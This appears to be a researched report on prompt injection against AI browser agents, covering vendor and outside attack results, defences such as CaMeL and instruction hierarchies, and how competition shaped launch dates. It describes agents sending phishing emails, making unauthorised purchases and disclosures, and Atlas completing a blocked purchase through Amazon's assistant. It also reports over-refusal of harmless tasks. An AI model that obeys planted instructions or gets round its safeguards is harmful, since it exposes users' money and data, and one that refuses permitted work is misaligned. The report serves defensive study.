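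The announcement ended by advising users to keep the agent signed out of their accounts when a task didn't need them, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions, such as telling it to deal with their email however it saw fit. Anthropic had given similar advice to developers in 2024, but Atlas was for the general public. VentureBeat quotes Willison as saying of Cowork, another Anthropic agent, that it wasn't fair to ask "regular non-programmer users" to look out for signs of prompt injection.

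OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set Atlas's final day as 9 August 2026, less than ten months after its launch. As with plugins, OpenAI kept the capability after ending the product, moving the agent's functions into the ChatGPT desktop app. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) described the decision as a reshuffle rather than a retreat.

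### The latest models from OpenAI

By August 2026, OpenAI was reporting far lower attack success rates. Its automated attacker succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.77% of indirect ones (TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026)). The indirect rate was 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes a test by Gray Swan, an outside firm that specialises in attacking AI systems. Gray Swan assembled 1,810 attacks on agents that write code, call tools or operate computers. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, an attacker succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did much better than its predecessor on both OpenAI's internal test and Gray Swan's, which is good evidence that it is harder to mislead. But someone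 who saw only the internal figure would think that attacks almost never worked, even though a patient attacker had about one chance in twelve in Gray Swan's test. The figures differ partly because OpenAI averages over single queries, while Gray Swan counts whether any of 15 attempts gets through. Gray Swan's test is the more independent, although the firm ran it with OpenAI, which published the result.

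OpenAI also tested for unwanted actions in ordinary workplace software, such as email and project management tools. It designed the tasks to make mistakes easy, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but there was always a safe way to finish. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome in 18.8% of these tasks, or 8.0% with its default instructions on when to ask for approval. Astra's rates were 3.4% without such instructions and 3.0% with them.

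With those default instructions, Astra still made an unauthorised transaction in 4.3% of the relevant tests and disclosed data improperly in 4.5%. Without them, the rates were 6.8% and 4.3%, so the instructions reduced unauthorised transactions but not improper disclosures. A person may miss a disclosure more easily than a pending payment, because it can look like any other message. These rates can't be compared with Operator's 13 errors in 100 tasks, because the Operator tasks were ordinary and OpenAI designed the new tests to cause trouble.

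### What the safety frameworks measured

Both companies had their own safety frameworks, which set the safeguards that dangerous capabilities require before release, and neither framework blocked these launches.

Anthropic assessed computer use under its Responsible Scaling Policy and kept Claude at AI Safety Level 2, so the model needed no additional safeguards. The company reasoned that computer use made the model's existing skills easier to apply but did not fundamentally increase them, so the main concerns were present-day harms. It treated the low rating as a reason to launch, arguing that it was better to encounter such problems before models became more dangerous.

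OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered persuasion, hacking, weapons of mass destruction and a model's ability to act autonomously. Operator inherited ratings of "Medium" for persuasion and "Low" for hacking from GPT-4o, its underlying model. OpenAI ran new tests in the other two categories, and Operator scored "Low" in both. It completed 1% of the tasks that tested whether it could help automate biological design work. On tests of whether it could obtain money and computing power and run copies of a language model, it often failed because it misread long strings of characters on the screen, such as Bitcoin addresses.

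These were sensible tests for catastrophic harm, and Operator's low scores were probably right, but they had almost no bearing on whether the product was safe for its users. For example, a model could send an email to the wrong person even if it couldn't copy a Bitcoin address. OpenAI also ran the two new assessments before adding its mitigations, so the "Low" ratings would have been the same if it had shipped Operator without safeguards against planted instructions.

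Later products received higher risk ratings and still launched, with more safeguards. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" for biological and chemical risk as a precaution. It rated Astra "Critical" for hacking, its highest level, and under its framework it paused any internal work with the model that did not meet the new security requirements. Neither the ratings nor the pause concerned instructions planted in a user's browser.

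A framework for catastrophes can reasonably leave out deleted emails, but then some other rule has to cover them. Neither company announced an attack success rate above which it would refuse to launch. Prompt injection did delay the full release of Claude in Chrome, which spent about a year in limited or preliminary release while Anthropic worked on its defences. That was a product decision, and "much closer to zero" was the nearest thing to a threshold that Anthropic gave when the pilot began.

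### Tests by outsiders, and the search for victims

Several security companies have attacked these products without the developers' involvement. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reports that in June 2026 LayerX got all six AI browsing tools it tested to leak data. Most of the vendors had not fixed the problem when the article appeared. The following month, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents within ten days, with Claude's Chrome extension among the targets.

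On 5 August 2026, Zenity presented the broadest of these studies, which found more than 20 security problems in products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* describes how Claude's extension sent phishing emails without the user's knowledge and could log in to protected accounts by waiting for one-time codes to arrive by email. Gulf News reported that Atlas sent a message to every contact in a WhatsApp account. In another test, OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing a purchase on Amazon, but Atlas then asked Amazon's shopping assistant, which OpenAI did not control, to complete it, and the assistant did.

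It's hard to rank the products on this evidence. SC Media thought only Google's Chrome came out well, while Gulf News reported that the researchers considered Atlas the best protected. Google was the only vendor to patch everything Zenity reported. The others said they couldn't reproduce some of the flaws, already knew about them or didn't think they were worth fixing. Zenity had shared its findings with OpenAI in January, and OpenAI said it had strengthened Atlas since then, so some of the attacks may have stopped working before the public heard of them.

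Zenity's success against Claude's extension is consistent with Anthropic's failure rate of 0% to 0.3%. A researcher who tries for weeks and then demonstrates the attack that worked shows that the product can fail, but not how often. Anthropic measured how often, but only for attacks in its own collection. An independent group with access to the current product, a fresh set of attacks and a full count of its failures could connect the two kinds of evidence. Gray Swan's test of Astra comes closest, but it covers computer use, coding and other tools, and OpenAI gives a single rate for all three.

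All the outside attacks described here were demonstrations, and none of the reports mentions a customer who lost money or data. AI agents did carry out a major real break-in at the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, but they came from one of OpenAI's own hacking evaluations, not from a consumer's browser. The absence of known victims is only mildly reassuring, because someone whose agent has quietly forwarded an email may never find out, and someone who notices a strange purchase may blame a stolen password. Anthropic says its library of attacks draws partly on monitoring of real-world use, which suggests it has seen attempts outside its own tests, but it hasn't published how many there were or how many succeeded.

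## Why is there still no complete defence against planted instructions?

A language model reads the developer's instructions, the user's request and any text from strangers as a single sequence of text. Nothing in the model forces it to treat one part of the sequence as commands and the rest as material to work on. Since 2022, researchers have found ways to make planted instructions succeed much less often and to limit the damage when they do. None of these methods completely protects an agent that can read anything and act on what it reads.

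### One stream of text

When Willison named prompt injection on 12 September 2022, he traced it to the way developers built software on GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. They joined pieces of text together, for example by pasting a customer's text after an instruction to translate it. Older websites had built database commands the same way, which made SQL injection possible.

Parameterised queries solved the problem for databases. The program sends the command with a gap in it and supplies the customer's text separately, so the text can fill the gap but can't change the command. This also blocks attacks nobody has thought of yet.

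Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. A reader told him that one OpenAI model already had both inputs, but instructions planted in the data still worked on it. By April 2023 he thought the idea was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement with the current architecture.

Chat models now receive labels showing whether a message came from the developer, the user or a tool. But a model learns from examples how much weight to give these labels, and nothing guarantees that it will apply what it learned to unfamiliar cases. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes the limitation as structural, since models work on "boundary-less streams of tokens".

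A strict boundary between instructions and data would also interfere with useful work. A user may want an assistant to do whatever their manager's latest email asks, in which case the data contains the instructions. The assistant has to judge which instructions the user would want it to follow, and it can judge wrongly even when no attacker is involved. Hines and colleagues mention "accidental" injections, in which a model acts on instructions that someone wrote for a human reader.

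The companies had plenty of warning about planted instructions. Microsoft launched Bing Chat 148 days after Willison's post, Anthropic released computer use 771 days after it, and OpenAI launched Atlas 1,135 days after it.

### Training the model to rank its instructions

OpenAI published its best-known attempt to teach models the missing distinction in April 2024, 13 months after it launched plugins. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared existing models to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed ranking the developer's instructions first, the user's second and text from tools last. A model would follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fit with the higher-ranked ones, and otherwise ignore it or refuse.

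The researchers taught GPT-3.5 Turbo this ranking with two kinds of examples. For harmless instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, gave the parts different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For hostile instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen them. A second model, which they rewarded for confusing the first, planted the hostile instructions in search results.

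The training improved robustness by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% against kinds of attack that the researchers had left out. It worked much better than explaining the ranking to the model in its standing instructions. The main drawback was that the model sometimes refused harmless requests that looked like attacks, though mostly on tests designed to provoke this.

Wallace and colleagues simplified the problem by treating every instruction on a web page as hostile, which is too strict for an agent that has to follow a how-to guide. They also expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks. A later paper, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), ranks instructions more finely, with five levels, and takes the severity of each violation into account during training. But the model still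 learns the ranking from examples, so the extra levels don't make it an enforced boundary.

### Marking untrusted text

A developer who can't retrain a model can still mark the untrusted text and tell the model not to obey anything in it. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested three ways of marking the text. They put symbols at its start and end, put a symbol between all the words, or converted the text into a code such as base64, which the model had to decode.

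The symbols at the start and end roughly halved the success rate of attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had been about 60%. With a symbol between the words, the rate was 3.1% when the model summarised documents and 8.0% when it answered questions about them. Encoding the text lowered these rates to 0% and 1.8%.

*RAISED* (2026) notes that the simplest version of marking needs no retraining and no second model. Putting symbols between the words didn't harm GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance on four standard language tests, but encoding the text harmed it badly. GPT-4 could handle encoded text on most tasks.

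These results come from 1,000 documents, each containing a variation of one simple attack that tried to make the model reply with a single keyword. A more persuasive attack might succeed more often. Hines and colleagues also warned that an attacker who learned which symbols marked the start and end of a document could easily get around them.

There is some doubt about why marking works. Hines and colleagues intended the marks to show the model where the text came from. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, in tests with Google's Gemini, marks inserted every few characters worked mainly by breaking up the attack's tokens. If that is the main reason, the protection depends on how an attack divides into tokens and may be much weaker in some languages.

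### Screening what comes in and what goes out

A company can also have a separate system check the text before the model acts on it. In Claude's Chrome extension, Anthropic scans whatever each tool returns with probes, which are usually small classifiers that work from a model's internal activity. If a probe detects a likely attack, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user. Another classifier compares Claude's next action with the user's request and blocks the action if they don't match.

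The action check can work without recognising an attack. If the user asked for a newsletter summary, Claude has no reason to open the user's bank account, however well the attacker worded the instruction. The check will be less reliable when the harmful action closely resembles the requested one, as when it sends the same email to one extra recipient.

In Anthropic's August 2026 tests, attacks almost never succeeded when both kinds of screening were in place. Screening doesn't have to slow the agent down much. *AttriGuard* (2026) found that agents with classifier-style filters took about as long as undefended agents, and sometimes less time.

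A system that screens for planted instructions is usually a model too, and an attacker can try to mislead it. Willison's first post included an example in which planted text caused an AI detector to report that nothing was wrong. Fooling two systems is harder than fooling one, but it may still be possible. David C is especially wary of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

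### Automated attackers

Training and screening both depend on having good examples of attacks. In December 2025 OpenAI described a language model that it had trained to find them, using reinforcement learning:

1. The attacker proposes some text to plant, such as an email.
2. A simulator shows how the browser agent would respond, including its private reasoning.
3. The attacker revises the text and tries again, several times if necessary.
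4. The training procedure rewards the attacker when its final version works.
5. OpenAI trains the browser agent to resist the successful attacks and uses them to improve its monitors and other safeguards.

OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the agent's private reasoning. It found attacks that unfolded over tens or hundreds of steps, and strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed. Human testers are still needed, though. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that human researchers consistently did better than automated systems at finding creative attacks.

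Without before-and-after figures for the Atlas update, it's hard to say how much this first round achieved. In 2026 the company reported much lower rates for each new model, and this kind of training may be part of the reason. The training takes a lot of computing power, and the company has to keep doing it. In 2022 Willison pointed out that every new version of a model may interpret text differently, so developers effectively have to start testing their defences again.

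Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, raised a more basic objection. He said such testing can catch obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic", and he wanted much clearer limits on what these systems may do and whose instructions they should follow (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). His objection is fair, but a company that has already launched a browser agent still needs to find the attacks that work against it.

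### Asking the user

Confirmation, which OpenAI used in both Operator and ChatGPT agent, requires a person to approve an action before the model takes it. This can stop an attack that has already got past both the model and its monitors.

Asking the user to confirm an action works only if the user notices the problem. Operator's 92% confirmation rate doesn't measure how often a busy person would spot a wrong address in the request. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions. Asking more often makes this worse and removes much of the reason for having an agent.

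### Limiting what the agent can do

The other approach is to assume that planted instructions will sometimes fool a model and to design the software so that this does little harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. Willison had suggested one way to do this in April 2023, about a month after plugins launched. His design uses two models, one that has tools but never sees untrusted text and another that reads the text but has no tools.

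CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, develops this idea further. Suppose a user asks it to email today's schedule to a colleague called John. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains the division of work:

1. The first model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that reads the calendar, formats the entries and emails them to John.
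2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. The second model formats the calendar entries. It can't call any tools.
4. The interpreter stores the result where the first model can't read it, with a label recording where it came from and who may see it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a security policy and allows or blocks the call.

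An instruction planted in the calendar can't add another email, because the first model finished writing the program before anything read the calendar. But the instruction can still change what John's email says.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent delegates tasks to others (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). They ran 949 attacks against each model, without any of the security policies in step 5.

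| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The attacks that succeeded even with CaMeL protecting each agent exploited the handover between agents. One agent copied untrusted text into its message to a second agent, and the second agent treated that message as a request from its user. The researchers fixed this by sending untrusted text through a separate channel.

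The low rates in the first column don't necessarily show that the models can resist planted instructions. Flash Lite completed only 28% of the harmless tasks, so it may often have been unable to do what the attacker wanted. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks even without an attack, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks. The researchers caution against reading GPT-5.5's score as immunity, because stronger attacks might have worked.

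Using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate on a separate set of multi-step professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Extending it across agents lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average. This is partly because the first model has to write a program for handling results it can't see. The researchers had to add the exact format of every tool's output to the tool descriptions before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

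CaMeL also takes more computing and time. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task. *AttriGuard* measured delays 10 to 100 times as long. Tallam and Miller (2025) add in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that someone must write and maintain a policy for each tool, which is a lot of work in an organisation with hundreds of them.

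Computer use makes the problem harder because an agent normally looks at the screen before deciding where to click, and CaMeL doesn't let the planning model see the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which that model plans for many possible screens in advance. An average plan had about 40 branches, compared with about four in a test with ordinary tools. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld. A hostile page could no longer add steps to the plan, but it could still mislead the model that read the screen and steer the agent into a branch that suited the attacker.

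Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler rule, which the company published ten days after OpenAI launched Atlas. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three properties requires supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. An email assistant could satisfy the rule by reading messages only from trusted senders or by sending messages only to trusted recipients. The 2023 attack that stole a user's email through ChatGPT plugins depended on all three properties.

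The rule is easy to understand, but Meta published no attack success rates for it. It also forbids unsupervised use of some of the most attractive products. For example, a browser agent signed in to the user's email has all three properties, so it needs supervision. Anthropic's action classifier is enough only if one considers it reliable. Meta expects some popular uses, such as background tasks, to be difficult to fit within the rule.

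Neither design stops a hostile page from distorting an answer, such as a recommendation for an apartment. They are still the best available protection against theft and unwanted actions, because they can keep working when the model has been fooled. OpenAI has also put more emphasis on limits of this kind. Its *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells companies that a valid login doesn't by itself establish which actions an agent may take.

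### What a 1% success rate means

If each attempt at an attack has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

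If a defence makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. That is a real obstacle if each attempt takes a person an hour, but a small one if a program can make thousands overnight.

The repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 showed that real attempts aren't independent, because some situations are much safer than others. In an extreme case where attacks always worked in one situation out of 100 and never in the rest, the average success rate would be 1%, but an attacker who tried 100 times in one randomly chosen situation would still have only a 1% chance of succeeding.

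Attackers also learn from their failures, which raises their chances on later attempts. Failed attempts can help the defender too, and David C advises developers to watch for failed tool calls as an early sign of an attack. The 63% figure is a useful illustration, but it could be much too high or too low for a particular product.

An attacker with many targets doesn't need to fool any particular person's agent. If 100,000 agents each read a planted instruction that works 0.1% of the time, it will succeed about 100 times on average, whether or not the agents' results are independent.

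### Can the problem be nearly solved but never fully solved?

In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams aimed at people. Two weeks earlier, David C had warned that prompt injection might never be completely mitigated the way SQL injection can be. Yet by September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had reported attack success rates well below 1% on their own tests.

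A defence can have a low measured attack success rate and still be incomplete, because the rate describes a particular collection of attacks, while a complete defence would have to stop every possible attack. Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, zero successes in 949 attacks were statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%, and that limit applies only to attacks like the ones they tried. Attackers who adapt to a defence have beaten most published defences.

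The low rates do suggest that an attacker now has to work much harder than in 2023, and that an ordinary planted instruction is much less likely to cause harm. But Willison argued in 2022 that a security measure that works 99% of the time only delays the attack that gets through. His argument is most persuasive when one successful attack could empty a bank account. A small failure rate may be acceptable for an agent that compares hotel prices and has no access to the user's accounts.

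Attackers may also put in more effort. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had not yet seen attackers make significant use of prompt injection, but expected them to spend considerable time and resources on it. If agents become more common and gain access to more money, better attacks will be worth developing.

Neither OpenAI nor David C claims to have proved that a solution is impossible, and their warnings are about today's language models. Wallace and colleagues suggested changing the architecture so that the model's internal representation of each token includes the rank of its source. Attackers would find this rank harder to fake, but the model would still have to learn to respect it.

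## Did competition set the launch dates?

Competition hurried at least one major launch. Google released its chatbot Bard in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, and employees say the company lowered its standards to do so. The evidence is weaker for other products. OpenAI squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to keep a launch date, but the insiders who described this didn't say a rival was the reason for the date. For the browser agents of 2025, the launch dates are almost the only evidence.

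### What would count as evidence

AI companies always have rivals, so the existence of a rival can't explain why a product shipped in May rather than July. Stronger evidence would be a company moving a date because of a rival, cutting its tests to keep a date, or waiving a safeguard for fear of falling behind. Of these, shortened tests are the weakest evidence on their own, because a company may be hurrying to please investors or to present at a conference.

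The most reliable sources are internal documents and officials who speak under their own names. Unnamed insiders may know just as much, but some may have lost an argument inside the company, and readers can't tell which. Two launches in the same week are very weak evidence that competition set the dates. If four companies each announced ten products a year on random days, about five pairs of announcements from different companies would fall on the same or consecutive days each year by chance.

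| Launch | What the company reportedly did | Evidence that a rival was the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bard, 2023 | Lowered its bar for release and launched despite a negative risk evaluation | Internal documents and many insiders |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Brought the date forward | Unnamed insiders; OpenAI denies a direct link |
| o3, April 2025 | Gave testers days instead of months | Unnamed insiders |
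| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Squeezed tests into a week to keep a date | Coincidence of dates |
| Browser agents, 2025 | Launched within months of one another | Coincidence of dates |

### Google and Bard

Google had its own chatbot, LaMDA, before ChatGPT came out, but had offered it to only a small number of people. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, declared a "code red" in response to ChatGPT. Less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut, a panel of Google executives met to discuss the company's AI plans, according to a New York Times article reprinted by Deccan Herald. Grant and Metz reported that Google also reassigned staff from several departments to help develop and release AI products before a conference in May. The reassigned staff included people from Trust and Safety, who normally looked for harms.

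The Times also saw a Google slide presentation with plans for more than 20 new products in 2023. The slides listed accuracy and safety as priorities for a search engine with chatbot features. For other products, Google would try to "curb" problems such as hate and toxicity without necessarily preventing them. The slides are written evidence that Google planned a weaker standard for some products, although that may be reasonable for a tool that makes phone wallpaper. A Google spokesperson said the company was still testing its technology internally to make sure it was helpful and safe.

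A Bloomberg investigation drew on internal documents and 18 current and former Google employees. According to Insurance Journal's reprint, *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance, called a meeting of her reviewers in December 2022 and suggested that faster releases might require compromises. Google scored products on their readiness for release. Child safety would still need a score of 100%, but 80% or 85% might be enough for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias.

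The reviewers then judged that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. It had given employees plane-landing advice that would lead to a crash and scuba-diving answers that could get someone killed. One employee wrote in February, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message. In March, according to people familiar with the matter, Gennai overruled her team's evaluation, and Bard opened to the public soon after.

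Gennai replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who decided on a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority, and some employees thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

Her reply confirms that the leaders knew about the risks and went ahead. She doesn't give competition as the reason, but the code red, the slides and the December meeting leave little doubt that it was. The timing at Google also points to competition, since the company held LaMDA back when no rival had a popular chatbot and launched Bard within months once one did. It is less clear how much safer a later launch would have been. Nobody had a reliable way to stop chatbots from making things up, so waiting until summer might not have fixed the scuba advice.

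Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft's Bing event. The timing looks like an attempt to pre-empt Microsoft, but an announcement commits a company to less than a release does, and Bard initially went only to testers. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called Google the "800-pound gorilla" of search and said, "I want people to know that we made them dance" (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*). Google had about 93% of the search market at the time, and Bing had slightly over 3%.

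Nadella's remarks show that Microsoft wanted to provoke Google, but not that it moved its launch date or skipped a test. OpenAI's reported warning against rushing GPT-4 into Bing suggests that it may have. Nadella later said his challenge to Google came from "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023).

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

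OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's developer conference. The Washington Post (reprinted in the Sun Journal) reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that some safety staff felt pressured to rush the catastrophic-risk tests to meet it. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. One of the Post's three sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

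A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, agreed that the tests had taken one week. He said the time had been "squeezed" but sufficient. His team had rehearsed in the weeks before and had evaluators waiting in different cities. In April he and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested.

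The fallback was a sensible precaution, but it also shows how firmly OpenAI held to the date, since a bad result would have changed the model but not the launch date. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and pointed out that it had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. The voice mode didn't reach its first users until July. Both sides therefore agree that OpenAI compressed the tests to fit a date. The Post's article doesn't mention Google's conference, so the idea that OpenAI chose the date to upstage Google is based on the timing of the two events.

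In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days (summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for the newer o3 (The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). The sources, eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models from outside, said the company wanted to keep up with competitors such as Google, Meta and xAI. One tester blamed demand for the technology (Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*). Demand is a slightly different explanation from competition, because a company with no rivals might also rush to meet it.

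OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke replied that the company had a "good balance" between speed and thoroughness (TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025)). Faster testing isn't necessarily worse, since computers can now run in an afternoon some checks that once took people weeks. But automated checks mostly find the problems their designers had in mind, which may be why Microsoft's missed Bing's hostility. The six months for GPT-4 also makes earlier testing look more careful than it was, because Bing's users were talking to an early version of that model before OpenAI released it.

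### GPT-5.2 and the browser agents

The clearest report of a changed launch date concerns GPT-5.2, a model upgrade. After Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Sam Altman declared a code red at OpenAI. The company had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but moved the target up to 9 December, according to a report by The Verge, relayed in iClarified's *OpenAI Accelerates GPT-5.2 Launch to Next Week Amid 'Code Red' [Report]* (2025). The model came out on 11 December. Some employees had reportedly asked for more time to improve the model, rather than to test its safety (*OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*).

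Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the launch was not a direct result of the code red (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said OpenAI had declared several code reds before and used them to focus staff on one goal, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). Neither statement rules out that OpenAI moved the launch to an earlier date. OpenAI was also hoping to raise another $100 billion and needed more subscribers to satisfy its investors (Fortune, 2025), so pressure from Google is hard to separate from pressure from investors.

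The browser agents came out close together. OpenAI launched three between January and October 2025, and Anthropic began its Chrome pilot in August. The companies may have been racing, or models everywhere may have become good enough at clicking to be worth selling. Anthropic's pilot had only 1,000 users, which seems too few for an attempt to overtake a competitor. The best-documented episode of rivalry that year, OpenAI's code red in December, made agents a lower priority. Altman told employees to delay work on them and on advertising so that the company could concentrate on ChatGPT, according to Sun (2025).

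### A model of the race

Economists and philosophers have tried to work out when competitors will give up safety for speed. The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which a journal published in 2016. It works as follows:

1. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
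3. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race.
4. The winner's project succeeds with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
5. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds.

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

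Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 to that team, because the project has a 0.8 chance of succeeding, so it gains about 0.008. It loses 0.005, because the risk of disaster rises by 0.01 in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. Cutting safety therefore leaves the team better off by about 0.003.

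The other team makes the same calculation, and both keep cutting safety until a further cut would lose them as much as it gains. This happens at a safety level of 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team still wins half the time. If both had kept complete safety, they would have had the same odds of winning and no disasters.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for other cases:

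| Teams | Enmity | µ | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More rivals usually increase the risk, while less enmity and a higher µ reduce it. A higher µ makes skill matter more and cutting corners matter less. Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing. When everyone knows everything, the leader can choose only as much safety as its lead allows. At e = 1, a team that is 0.3 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.3, and if it chose more, the second team would gain by undercutting it. The average lead between two random teams is one-third, so the average safety level is also one-third, which leaves a 67% risk.

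Later models disagree with the 2013 result about whether secrecy makes a race safer. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that public information is less risky than private information. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, although those who learn that they are close cut safety drastically. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. It would be unwise to base a policy of secrecy on the 2013 result.

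Armstrong and colleagues agree with Emery-Xu and colleagues that a close race is dangerous, and Google's situation in 2023 fits that description. Anyone could try ChatGPT, and Google had a chatbot of its own that might match it. An experiment with human players also suggests that competition affects safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and that they also responded to what their opponent had just done. This evidence is only suggestive, because players in a simplified game have no lawyers or reputation to worry about.

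### Where product launches differ from the model

Armstrong and colleagues considered a race to build the first very powerful AI, with one winner and one possible disaster. The chatbot market, however, has had several winners. Companies launch new versions every few months, and one that ships a bad product can lose customers while its rivals carry on.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race with many rounds, in each of which teams share a market in proportion to their speed. A team that skips precautions moves faster, but it earns nothing from a round if others find out, which they may. In a related model, *To regulate or not* (2019), skipping precautions can cause a setback that affects only the team that skipped them, and the setback becomes more likely the more often the team does so.

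If skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast as one careful rival, it gets 60% of the round's market instead of 50%. Leaving aside the cost of precautions and any final prize, skipping them is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below one in six. If the company becomes three times as fast, it gets 75%, and the limit rises to one in three.

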